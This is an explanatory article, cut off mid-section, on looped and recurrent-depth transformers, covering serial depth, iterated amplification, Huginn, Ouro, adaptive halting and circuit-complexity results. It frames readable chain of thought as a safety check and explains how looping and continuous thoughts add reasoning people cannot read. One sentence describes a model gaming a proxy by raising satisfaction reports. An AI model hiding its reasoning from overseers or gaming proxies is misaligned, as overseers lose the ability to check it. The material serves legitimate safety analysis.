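# Looped and recurrent-depth transformers: added serial depth without reasoning tokens

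## Question trees, distilled models and the depth of one forward pass

A looped transformer is a language model that runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each piece of text. The ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, runs each layer once. Looping gives a model more steps of computation in sequence without writing those steps out as text.

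An older proposal for training AI on hard questions makes it easiest to see what the extra steps might be good for and what people lose by not being able to read them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed splitting a question that is too hard for anyone to judge into smaller questions that a model can answer, then training one fast model to give the combined answer directly. The splitting can produce a very long sequence of steps, all in plain language, but the fast model is limited to the steps that fit in one forward pass.

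### What happens in a forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first adds information from the vectors at earlier positions to the vector at each position, and learned weights determine how much comes from each. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Each layer after the first works on the output of the layer before it. The model uses the top layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

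A forward pass is one run from the input to that prediction. The software then samples a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass. To avoid recomputing earlier positions, it stores their keys and values for every layer in the KV cache. These are the vectors through which later tokens attend to earlier ones.

Information in this arrangement moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose a 60-layer model is processing the seventh token, and the product of two numbers first appears in the output of layer 50. Layers 51 to 60 can use the product at that position and at every later one, but layer 10 cannot use it at any position, because it reads only the output of layer 9. A longer text doesn't help, because the network processes the extra positions in parallel, and any chain of steps through them still passes through at most 60 layers.

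Once a model has written an intermediate result as a token, the next forward pass takes that token in at layer 1 and can use the whole stack of layers to build on it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bases a safety argument on this. It argues that a transformer can carry information from later layers to earlier ones only through its chain of thought, the reasoning tokens it writes before its answer and then reads back. A model that needs a long enough sequence of steps must therefore write some of its reasoning in tokens that people can read.

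Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, each using the result of the one before. It differs from the total amount of computation. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but only three rounds if the additions within a round happen at the same time (four, then two, then one). Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a measure from complexity theory called circuit depth. They take the shallowest circuit of simple operations that computes the same function as the network, and its depth is the length of its longest path. They cap the circuit's size, because a huge lookup table would otherwise make every function shallow. With this measure, they don't have to decide whether, say, a normalisation step counts as a separate layer.

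For most purposes the count of layers is still a decent guide. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the circuit depth of a standard transformer at about

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the number of tokens in the text. The logarithms come from the rounds of adding. With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 86 steps per layer and 5,160 for the forward pass. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 steps to that total, while doubling the number of layers adds 5,160. The formula assumes ordinary dense attention, and Sheffield and colleagues point to a few recent open models, Kimi-K3 among them, that pack noticeably more depth into each layer.

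### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues started with the problem that some tasks lack a training signal. A model can learn to play Go because each game has a winner, and to classify photographs because people can label them. But nobody can supply the correct answer to which of two transit systems a city should build, and waiting to see how the chosen system turns out takes a decade per data point. A model could instead be trained on a convenient proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, but if it optimises that proxy hard enough, it may find ways to raise the reports without improving the system.

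Iterated amplification lets a human expert consult copies of the current model. Given a question, the expert asks a fixed number of sub-questions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then answers the original question. The expert and the copies together form the amplified system. The model trains on pairs of questions and final answers, so that it learns to predict the amplified system's answer from the question alone. The expert then repeats the process with the improved model.

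The model starts by answering at random, so the expert is effectively working alone. The model first learns to answer the questions that the expert can answer without help. The expert can then use those answers to solve slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn, and so on. Each question is split only one level deep at a time, because the model's quick answer to a sub-question replaces all the further splitting it would otherwise need. The copies of the model don't have to work together efficiently. If ten copies do 10% better than one copy alone, the single copy can still learn from them. To reduce the expert's workload, a second model learns to imitate how the expert chooses sub-questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data.

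*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the scheme as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M.

The full procedure behind an answer is a question tree, in which a question is split into sub-questions, these are split again, and the answers are combined on the way up. Christiano had described the idealised limit of such trees in 2016. Suppose a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who is consulting another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It could never be run, but it defines what a person would conclude with unlimited help from copies of themselves, and so gives real systems a target to approximate. Christiano said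 he did not know whether the versions one could build would be as capable as the models inside them, or would stay true to the human's judgment.

Distillation is the training step that packs the amplified system into a single fast model, called the distilled model. The term is now also used more broadly. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* applies it to any training of an initially weaker model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, and stresses that copying an ability produced by reinforcement learning into another model takes far fewer resources than the reinforcement learning did. That is encouraging for learning by imitation in general, but it doesn't settle whether a model can learn to imitate a whole tree of calls in a single forward pass.

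Distillation keeps the answers, but Christiano and colleagues wrote that the question tree is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the finished model will generally not follow the steps that produced its training data. They saw this as a strength. They wanted the model to be free to consider an interesting problem as a whole, since solving it in separate pieces can be far less efficient.

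### Why readable sub-questions mattered

In the transit example, Christiano and colleagues split the comparison of two designs into usefulness, costs and possible risks. They split costs into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The tree lets someone who could never check the verdict on the whole system check whether a cited project is comparable. It also makes value judgments visible, since someone has to decide at some node how to weigh money today against money in thirty years.

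Ought, a research organisation that worked on splitting up reasoning tasks, based its case for this kind of supervision on the same point. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts systems that people judge by their results with systems that people trust because they understand the process. Its example of a process is a review of the evidence on iron supplements, which asks whether each study addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial, and whether its risk of bias is tolerable. A reader can check each answer against the study. Ought places MuZero, a game-playing system, at the other end of the range. MuZero's three networks have names that suggest separate jobs, and one of those jobs is modelling how the game unfolds. But training adjusted all three together to win games, so the "dynamics" network need not represent the game's dynamics in a form a person could use.

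The resulting safety argument is that the less computation happens inside a black box, and the less uninterpretable intermediate state there is, the easier it is for people to know what each component does and the harder it is for a model to hold extensive knowledge without revealing it. Ought did not claim that systems could do without neural networks. One of its sketches, a search engine, distils the module for each sub-question into its own small network but keeps the connections between modules. Iterated amplification distils those connections too.

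The approach has two weaknesses. First, Ought conceded that training a whole system end to end on an overall score will almost always improve that score, and that the components soon stop matching their names, so pursuing higher scores works against keeping the trees readable. Second, the approach requires hard questions to split into parts that make sense separately, which Ought called the fundamental problem. The original experiments did not test this, because they used a hand-coded algorithm instead of a human expert.

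### Depth, size and critical path

A question tree's depth is the number of times the question splits before reaching the leaves, which are sub-questions simple enough to answer directly. Its total size is the number of model calls it takes. Its critical path is the longest chain of calls in which each call needs an earlier answer, which determines how long the tree takes if there are enough machines to run everything else in parallel.

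The length of the critical path depends heavily on whether a node's sub-questions need each other's answers. Christiano and colleagues used toy tasks of both kinds. In one, the model must sum a function over all strings that match a pattern with wildcards. The decomposition fills the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results. The two halves are independent, so they can run at the same time. In another task, the model is given a permutation σ of 64 items and must find where an item x ends up after σ is applied k times. To get σ²ᵏ(x), the decomposition first asks for σᵏ(x), then asks where that item goes after another k applications. The second sub-question includes the answer to the first, so it can't be written until the first is answered.

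Suppose a 60-layer model runs a tree with five levels of splitting and three sub-questions at each node. Assume also that each call is a single forward pass, which is an underestimate because real calls write many tokens and each token needs another pass. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes that split and 243 leaves, each of which takes one call.

Suppose first that the sub-questions are independent. Each splitting node then needs one call to ask all three and one to combine the answers. With 121 splitting nodes and 243 leaves, the tree makes 2 × 121 + 243 = 485 calls. The critical path runs down one branch and back up. It has two calls at each of the five splitting levels and one at the leaf, for a total of 11 calls, or 660 layers.

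If each sub-question depends on the answer before it, a node needs three calls to ask its sub-questions and one to combine the answers. The whole tree then takes 4 × 121 + 243 = 727 calls. No two of them can run at the same time, so the critical path is all 727 calls, or 43,620 layers.

| Levels of splitting | Independent: total calls | Independent: critical path | Dependent: total calls and critical path |
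|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 53 | 7 | 79 |
| 4 | 161 | 9 | 241 |
| 5 | 485 | 11 | 727 |

Each further level of the tree adds two calls to the critical path when the sub-questions are independent, and roughly triples the path when each sub-question depends on the answer before it. Realistic trees fall somewhere between. For example, separate copies of the model can assess a transit design's cost and usefulness at the same time, but its risks have to be identified before any copy can examine them closely. In the procedure that Christiano and colleagues describe, an expert reads each answer before choosing the next sub-question, so the calls run in sequence even where the subject matter would allow more of them to run in parallel.

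Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest sequential computation a system can do between two points that people can read. In the dependent tree, this is 60 layers out of 43,620, because every call starts and ends with text, and it stays at 60 however long the critical path grows. Sheffield and colleagues count systems of several models in the same way, so adding more models leaves the opaque serial depth at that of one forward pass as long as the models exchange ordinary language.

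### Sixty layers for the whole tree

A distilled model that answers in one forward pass must work out the answer in 60 sequential layers. The independent tree used 11 times as many sequential layers, and the dependent tree used 727 times as many. More training does not add layers, so Sheffield and colleagues count the depth as unchanged when a model is taught to do several steps of written reasoning in one forward pass.

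This mismatch does not necessarily make distillation impossible, because a critical path belongs to one way of answering a question, and another way may be shorter. In the permutation task, following one item through 32 rounds takes 32 lookups in a row. But a network that works on all 64 items at once can combine the permutation with itself to get two rounds, combine that result with itself to get four, and reach 32 rounds after five such steps. Christiano and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this task, with six layers for reading the permutation and three for the question. Trees also use calls for work that a single network could skip, such as phrasing a sub-question for a copy that doesn't have the context. But there are formal reasons to think that some problems have no shortcut, so one shouldn't be expected for every tree.

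Where there is no shortcut, the model needs more serial depth, and there are three ways to add it. The most direct is to build a network with more layers. Each new layer has its own weights, which take up memory and need training, and matching even the independent tree's critical path would take 660 layers. Sheffield and colleagues find little growth in the depth of open-weight models over recent years, and none of those that reason in writing exceeds 17,000 steps on their measure, about three times the figure for the 60-layer example above.

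Developers have instead relied on written reasoning. The model runs through all its layers again for each token of a chain of thought, so 727 tokens, a short chain by current standards, provide 43,620 layers in sequence. This is slow because the model has to generate the tokens one after another. It also has to compress each intermediate result into words, but that appeals to people who want to check the reasoning.

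The third way is looping, which sends the vectors through the same layers again before the model writes anything. Sebastian Raschka gives a small example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44 layers, with no additional weights. If a model repeats its entire stack k times between tokens, Sheffield and colleagues multiply its opaque serial depth by k. Eleven loops of the 60-layer stack would total 660 layers, the same length as the critical path of the independent tree. The tree passes on ten intermediate results as text along that path, while the looped model would pass on ten as vectors.

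## How a looped transformer works

Running a stack of layers eleven times requires few new components, but training the network to make the repeated passes useful is harder. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters (learned weights). Huginn is a useful example because the paper explains most of its design and reports two training runs that failed.

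### Input, shared block, output

Huginn has eight layers in three groups. Two layers, the prelude P, turn the tokens into vectors. Four layers form the shared block R. The last two, the coda C, turn the block's final output into probabilities for the next token. For a text x and r loops, the model computes

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ).

Both e and each s contain one vector per token, so each loop updates all positions at once. In the earlier example of a 60-layer network, layer 10 could not use a product that first appeared in layer 50. But in a looped block, the bottom layer can use what the top layer computed in the previous loop.

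The number of parameters stays the same no matter how many times the block runs. Huginn has about 1.5 billion parameters in the prelude and coda, 1.5 billion in the block, and 0.5 billion in the token table, which assigns each token its starting vector. Each loop applies the block's 1.5 billion parameters again. The counts of applied parameters in the table below exclude the token table's 0.5 billion.

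| Loops | Parameters stored | Parameters applied per token | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 billion | 3 billion | 8 |
| 4 | 3.5 billion | 7.5 billion | 20 |
| 16 | 3.5 billion | 25.5 billion | 68 |
| 32 | 3.5 billion | 49.5 billion | 132 |
| 64 | 3.5 billion | 97.5 billion | 260 |

Geiping and colleagues calculate that at 32 loops the model does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a loop can't start until the previous one has finished, so r loops take r times as long as a single pass through the block.

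### From halting units to recurrent depth

Varying how long a network computes is an older idea than the transformer. Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time, normally updating a state vector once for each. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) allowed several updates per element. After each update, a small halting unit computes a number between 0 and 1 from the state, and the network moves to the next element once these numbers add up to at least 0.99.

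Suppose the halting unit outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 over three updates. The total passes 0.99 at the third update, so the network stops there. The first two states get weights of 0.2 and 0.5, and the third gets the remainder, 0.3. The network passes on the weighted average of the three states. Averaging lets training adjust the halting unit smoothly, but it relies on the average still being a meaningful state.

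Without a limit, such a network tends to keep computing for as long as it can. Graves therefore added a penalty to the training loss, τ × (N + R), where N is the number of updates and R is the remainder. In the example, the penalty is 3.3τ. He had to choose τ by hand, and the results were quite sensitive to it. Penalising the expected number of updates instead worked badly, because the networks kept that number low by putting nearly all the weight on the first update. They then went on computing and made the final state so large that it dominated the average anyway.

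In one experiment, the network received 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to determine whether the number of ones was odd. With a single update, its error rate was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a variable number of updates and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. Its predictions of ordinary text improved much less, although it used more updates at places that are hard to predict, such as the spaces between words.

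*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani et al., 2018) combined this idea with the transformer. The Universal Transformer repeats its step in depth, updating the vectors of all tokens in parallel, whereas a recurrent network repeats its step along the text. It applies halting to each position separately, so different tokens can get different numbers of loops. Dehghani and colleagues found that this halting improved accuracy on several tasks.

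*ALBERT* (2019) used the same weights in every layer (weight tying), which greatly reduced the number of parameters. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) notes that ALBERT dropped the Universal Transformer's variable stopping point.

Tying alone doesn't produce a recurrent-depth model, because it adds no serial depth. A 12-layer model with one set of weights for all its layers stores about a twelfth as many layer weights as an unshared one, but both run 12 layers in sequence. Running the tied layer more times after training is unlikely to help. If the model always stopped after 12 passes in training, its output stage was never trained on the state after 20. *ALBERT* reports that the vectors kept oscillating from layer to layer instead of settling, so a later state may not resemble the one the output stage was trained on. In 2024, Bae and colleagues converted ordinary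 language models to run two or three loops. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that those models got worse when they looped more.

### Huginn's design and training

The prelude and coda are separate from the loop because the outer layers of a transformer seem to do a different job from the middle ones. Studies of ordinary models found that the first and last layers differ from the rest, while the middle layers are largely interchangeable. The early layers, for instance, combine pieces of words into single concepts. A model needs to do that only once, so it makes sense to repeat only the middle layers.

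The block receives the prelude's output e again at every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare looping to gradient descent, which improves a guess through many small corrections, each based on both the current guess and the data. If e entered only at the start, later loops could use only what the state still held of it. For each token, Huginn joins the state and e, which contain 5,280 numbers each, and a learned matrix reduces the result to 5,280 numbers. Adding the two vectors worked just as well in smaller models, but joining them worked best at full size.

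The starting state is random to encourage path independence, which means that the loops should settle on the same state for a given text wherever they start. This pushes the block to learn a rule that improves whatever state it receives, whereas a fixed starting point would let it learn a set series of steps. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the block the loop number as an input, but this fitted badly with path independence and produced models that could not make use of more loops than they had in training. The model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), however, gives its block a vector for the loop number at every step, and its design still allows the number of loops to change after training.

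At each training step, the training software draws Huginn's loop count at random from a distribution with a mean of about 32. Most draws fall below the mean, and a few are far above it. The coda therefore has to make predictions from states after many different numbers of loops, which makes Huginn a recurrent-depth model. All processors use the same loop count at a given step because otherwise most would sit idle waiting for the one with the most loops.

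Training uses backpropagation, which goes backwards through the computation to work out how to change each weight. This requires storing the intermediate results of each step it goes back through, so memory use would normally grow with the number of loops. Huginn's training limits this by going back through only the last eight loops. The prelude still learns because its output enters each of those eight loops directly.

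This saving has a drawback for long computations. If the model runs 32 loops, training doesn't measure how a change at loop 5 would have affected the answer, so it can't directly reinforce an intermediate result from loop 5 that becomes useful only at loop 32. The early loops improve only because they share weights with the last eight.

Huginn's two failed training runs show that a network with a loop doesn't necessarily use it. In the first, each pass through the block made the vectors for different tokens more alike, until every token had the same vector. Geiping and colleagues then changed the normalisation (the steps that keep vectors at a steady size) and the way the state and the input combine. The second run seemed to go well at first, but the model's predictions were equally good with one loop or 32, because the block had learned not to use the incoming state. The third run, with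 another change to the normalisation and a lower learning rate, succeeded and processed about 800 billion tokens. The resulting model's scores depend on how many loops it runs, especially in mathematics.

### Deciding when to stop

Huginn has no halting unit, but it can stop early. After each loop, the software compares the model's prediction for the next token with the prediction from one loop earlier. If the two distributions differ by less than 0.0005 in KL divergence, it accepts the prediction and moves on. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, Huginn needed on average 3.5 more loops for moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. A token that stops early has no keys and values for the loops it skipped, so later tokens attend to the ones from its last loop. This works because the same weights produce the keys and values in every loop.

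Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a gate for this decision. Their two Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters in 24 and 48 layers. They run the entire stack up to four times, for 96 and 192 layers in sequence, and the input tokens enter only at the start. After loop t, the gate computes λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The probability that a token exits at loop t is then

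p(t) = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁),

and the last loop takes whatever probability remains.

This calculation comes from *PonderNet* (2021), a revision of Graves's method. The numbers used above (0.2, 0.5 and 0.4) give exit probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.24 for the four loops, with running totals of 0.2, 0.6, 0.76 and 1. The user sets a threshold, and the model exits at the first loop where the running total reaches it. A threshold of 0.5 gives two loops here, 0.7 gives three, and 0.9 gives all four. Ouro uses the exit probabilities to average the prediction errors during training. When it generates text, it uses the state from a single loop, whereas Graves's network averages the states.

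For each token, the training loss is

Σₜ p(t) ℓ(t) − β H(p),

where ℓ(t) is the prediction error after loop t and H(p), the entropy, is larger when the probability is more evenly spread. Without the entropy term, the gate would soon send everything to the last loop. Later loops usually predict a little better, so training shifts probability towards them. They then receive more of the training signal, which makes them better still. The entropy term counteracts this by pulling each token's exit probabilities towards equal shares for all four loops.

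A second stage of training freezes the language model and adjusts only the gate. For each token, Zhu and colleagues measure I, the amount by which one more loop reduced the prediction error (zero if the error did not fall), and train the gate to continue with probability σ(50 × (I − 0.005)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The target probability is 0.90 if the loop reduced the error by 0.05, but still 0.44 if it brought no improvement, so this stage gives a much weaker signal to stop than to continue.

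Zhu and colleagues found that, at an average of 2.5 loops, the model scored 66% on MMLU when the gate had been through this second stage and about 64% when it hadn't. A simple rule that ends looping once the hidden state has almost stopped changing came within one or two points of the fully trained gate.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, studied why learned gates don't perform better. During training, a gate determines both where the model exits and how much each loop learns, because the gate's probabilities weight the errors. To separate these two effects, they trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions, some with a gate and others with a fixed weight for each loop and no gate. Simple rules based on the model's confidence, applied after training to the models without a gate, often matched or beat learned gates. Fitting new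 gates to finished models suggested that the main problem was the gate's effect on the model's training, and that a more complex gate would not solve it. On the released Ouro models, the gate was competitive with the simple rules but not always the best choice.

*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) disputes that Ouro's loop count reflects difficulty. Most tokens exit at the same loop, either 2 or 3 depending on the threshold, and the great majority exit at about the same depth as their neighbours. The paper attributes this to the entropy term, which applies to each token separately. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because if the gate gave each of the four loops a probability of 0.25, every token would reach a threshold of 0.5 at loop 2 and 0.7 at loop 3, regardless of difficulty. So although Ouro can vary its depth from token to token, the loop it stops at is weak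 evidence of how much computation a token needed.

### Converting an existing model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute; Geiping and colleagues used up to 4,096 processors for Huginn. To use less, McLeish and colleagues converted three small existing models, TinyLlama, OLMo and Llama, each with about a billion parameters, into looped models. The conversion is possible because each transformer layer adds its result to a running vector. All the layers therefore work with roughly the same kind of vector, and a block from the middle can accept its own output as input.

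TinyLlama has 22 layers. McLeish and colleagues made the first four into the prelude, the last four into the coda, and the eight before the coda into the shared block. They discarded the other six, which left about 73% of the original parameters. They also added a matrix that feeds the prelude's output into every loop, as in Huginn. In training, they started with a low average number of loops and gradually raised it. This saved much computation, and the model predicted text as well as one trained with the full number throughout.

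Removing six layers damages a model, so it first has to recover its ordinary language ability, a stage McLeish and colleagues call healing. They trained TinyLlama on 26 billion tokens of web text, then on 26 billion tokens of mixed text that included mathematics. Healing raised the looped model's score on a set of hard science questions by five points. With 32 loops, the model solved 51.2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 45.2% for the original model after the same further training. The looped model ran 264 layers in sequence to get this result, 12 times as many as the original.

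Starting from pretrained weights gives a looped model a large head start. McLeish and colleagues compared a looped model built from Llama's layers with one that started from random weights. The Llama-based model was still ahead after 120 billion training tokens, and they estimated from the trend that the other would need at least 950 billion to catch up. They tested only models of around a billion parameters and did not claim that the method would work for much larger ones.

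Conversion can also leave the original model usable. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) divides a Qwen model with half a billion parameters into the same three stages, but the added parts take effect only from the second loop on, so a single loop reproduces the original model's computation. On a task that requires repeating the same operation many times, training just 6 million added parameters gave 83.8% accuracy, about the same as the 84.0% from training 180 million parameters across the whole block. If that holds for larger models, a developer could add loops to a finished model without spending much on training.

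### What loops cost

McLeish and colleagues estimate the computation needed to train a looped model as

(6N₁ + 2N₂) × D,

where D is the number of training tokens. N₁ counts the parameters in the passes that backpropagation covers, and N₂ counts those in the passes that only run forward. A parameter counts again each time the model uses it. For Huginn at 32 loops, N₁ is 13.5 billion (the prelude, the coda and eight loops) and N₂ is 36 billion (the other 24 loops). That gives 153 billion operations per token. Going back through all 32 loops would take 297 billion, so the shortcut saves nearly half the computation as well as most of the memory.

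Using more loops can also make training unstable. Zhu and colleagues first trained Ouro with eight loops, but the training error kept jumping. They suspected that small disturbances grew as the training signal passed back through each loop, and they cut the number to four. For the larger Ouro model, they also duplicated the 24 layers to make 48 and continued training, so some of its depth comes from extra layers with their own weights.

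Variable depth complicates reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. The fast software that usually generates these answers is designed to run every token through the same sequence of layers. Zhu and colleagues tried two workarounds, but neither produced a significant improvement.

During inference, the biggest drawback apart from latency is often the memory used by the KV cache. Each loop computes its own keys and values in every layer of the block, and a standard implementation stores them all. If the whole stack loops, the cache size is proportional to r × L × S × d, where r is the number of loops, L the number of layers, S the number of tokens and d the length of each key or value vector, so four loops need four times as much cache memory as one.

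With 32 loops, Huginn stores keys and values for 132 layers per token. In 16-bit numbers, these take up about 2.8 megabytes per token and 11.4 gigabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens, more than the 7 gigabytes for the weights. A single loop would need only 0.7 gigabytes. The memory saved by having fewer parameters can therefore disappear on long texts, unless the loops share a cache, which both Huginn and Ouro can do to some extent.

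Yang and colleagues use a design called the parallel loop transformer, which also keeps the delay close to that of a single pass. In an ordinary looped model, a token's second loop starts from that token's own state after the first loop. In the parallel version, it starts from the previous token's first-loop state, which the model has already computed, so all the loops for the newest token can run at the same time.

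The parallel design also gives up some serial depth. The final loop for the newest token takes in that token directly, along with an older state from the preceding token. A parallel model with four loops therefore runs the block's layers only once in sequence between reading the newest token and predicting the next one. The chain of four sequential loops still exists, but it starts several tokens back.

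### Continuous thoughts and pause tokens

Two other methods also give a model more computation without readable reasoning, and both do it by making the sequence longer. Coconut, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, takes the top layer's vector at the last position and feeds it back in as if it were the next token, which it can do several times before the model answers. These vectors, called continuous thoughts, replace written reasoning. A simpler method places pause tokens, sometimes called filler tokens, before the answer. These are fixed tokens with no content of their own that give the model extra positions to compute with.

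*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* groups pause tokens and Coconut together, because both add positions to the text, and sets them apart from looping, which adds passes at the positions already there. For serial depth, however, Coconut is closer to looping. The software knows the pause tokens in advance, so they add no serial depth, just as a longer question adds none. A continuous thought doesn't exist until the pass before it has finished, so each one adds another full pass through the stack. A 60-layer model gives these figures:

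| Before the answer | Layers in sequence | Positions added | Readable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pause tokens | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Ten continuous thoughts | 660 | 10 | 0 |
| Eleven loops of the whole stack | 660 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten written reasoning tokens | 660 | 10 | 10 |

Looping adds no length to the text, and *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* lists its context cost as none, but it takes more memory if every loop keeps its own keys and values. Ten continuous thoughts add ten positions to the cache, regardless of the question's length. Eleven loops with separate caches store eleven times as many entries for every position, including those in the question. In return, looping processes the entire text at greater depth. By the end of the eleventh loop, the vector for each word in the question has been through 660 layers, whereas Coconut leaves those vectors as they were after 60 and does its further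 computation only at the new positions.

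## The case that loops supply the missing depth

With a 60-layer stack, writing ten tokens and looping eleven times both give 660 layers in sequence. A line of theoretical work argues that the two differ greatly in what they can compute, and that loops make better use of that depth. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) proposes that many reasoning problems need a lot of depth but not many parameters. If that is right, a distilled model can match a question tree by running a few layers many times, rather than having 660 layers of separate weights.

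### Circuits of constant and growing depth

The proofs compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute one bit from input bits or the outputs of other gates. A circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so theorists consider a family with one circuit for each length n and ask how quickly the circuits must grow as n does. The classes below all limit the number of gates to a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, but differ in depth and in the kind of gate. A majority gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1.

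| Class | Gates | Depth for inputs of length n | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Majority, AND, OR, NOT | Constant | Adding n numbers |
| NC1 | At most two inputs each | Proportional to log n | Evaluating a nested formula |
| TC1 | Majority, AND, OR, NOT | Proportional to log n | Finding whether a path joins two points |
| NC | At most two inputs each | Proportional to some fixed power of log n | Solving a system of linear equations |
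| P | At most two inputs each | Polynomial in n | Evaluating an arbitrary circuit |

Logarithms are to base 2 and grow slowly, so log n is 10 for an input of 1,024 symbols and only 20 for about a million. NC therefore contains the problems that can be solved fast with enough processors in parallel, while P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, whether or not parallel processors can make it fast. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and that NC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved either.

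### Why a fixed stack falls short

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) start from their earlier result that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. This is because the most sequential step in a layer, attention included, is adding up many numbers. A circuit with majority gates, which can count, adds n numbers in a constant number of levels, provided that each number has at most about log n bits. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of levels of gates, and 60 layers become 60 times as many, however long the text is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a circuit depth that does grow with the length of the text, but only because they build every sum from two-input operations.

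Evaluating nested logical formulas, such as (true AND false) OR (NOT false), probably lies outside TC0. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that this problem is complete for NC1, which means that a translation simple enough for a TC0 circuit turns any problem in NC1 into a formula to evaluate. If a fixed-depth transformer could evaluate every formula, TC0 would therefore contain all of NC1, so no such transformer exists if the two classes differ.

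This matters for distillation because a formula is a question tree in its simplest form. Each operation is a yes-or-no question, and its parts are sub-questions that don't depend on each other. The model has to evaluate the whole tree in one pass.

The result concerns formulas of unlimited length. It doesn't rule out a 60-layer model that evaluates every formula of 1,024 leaves, since ten levels of nesting might take four layers each. It also doesn't establish the length at which a given model must start to fail.

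### A formula with 1,024 leaves

A balanced formula with 1,024 true or false values at the bottom has 1,023 operations on ten levels, with 512 on the lowest level, 256 on the next, and so on up to one at the top. A looped model that resolves one level per loop needs ten loops. In the first loop, 512 positions in the text each compute one operation, and in the second, 256 positions combine those results. A chain of thought that resolves one operation per written token needs 1,023 tokens.

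The size of this gap depends on how much a single pass through the layers can do. If one pass resolves two levels, the looped model finishes in five loops, and the written chain can handle three operations per token.

| Levels resolved per pass | Loops | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 5 | 341 |
| 5 | 2 | 33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

A capable model narrows the gap between loops and written steps on a formula of this size, but the gap widens again on longer formulas. With a million leaves and five levels per pass, evaluating the formula takes four loops or 33,825 written steps.

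An unbalanced formula can be about as deep as it is long. In *a* AND (*b* OR (*c* AND (…))), with 1,024 leaves, each operation depends on the result of the one inside it. A model that works from the inside out, one operation per loop, needs 1,023 loops, so looping saves no steps over writing out the intermediate results as tokens.

A less obvious method is faster. Each operation either leaves the value from inside unchanged ("AND true" and "OR false"), makes it false ("AND false"), or makes it true ("OR true"). A looped model can combine two neighbouring operations into one of these three kinds before computing the inner value, so it can halve the chain in each loop and finish in ten loops. For other shapes, the model can cut out a part with between a third and two thirds of the leaves. It evaluates that part and, at the same time, evaluates the rest twice, once for each value the missing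 part could have. Each cut leaves pieces at most about two thirds as large, so 1,024 leaves take roughly 17 rounds of cutting.

In principle, the number of loops needed grows only with the logarithm of the formula's length, whatever its shape. But for an unbalanced formula, the weights have to implement a method very different from how a person would work through it.

### Loops that grow with the logarithm of the length

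Merrill and Sabharwal proved that about log n loops are enough to solve two kinds of problem that a fixed stack of layers probably can't. One is recognising regular languages, which are sets of texts that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading from left to right. Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles is an example.

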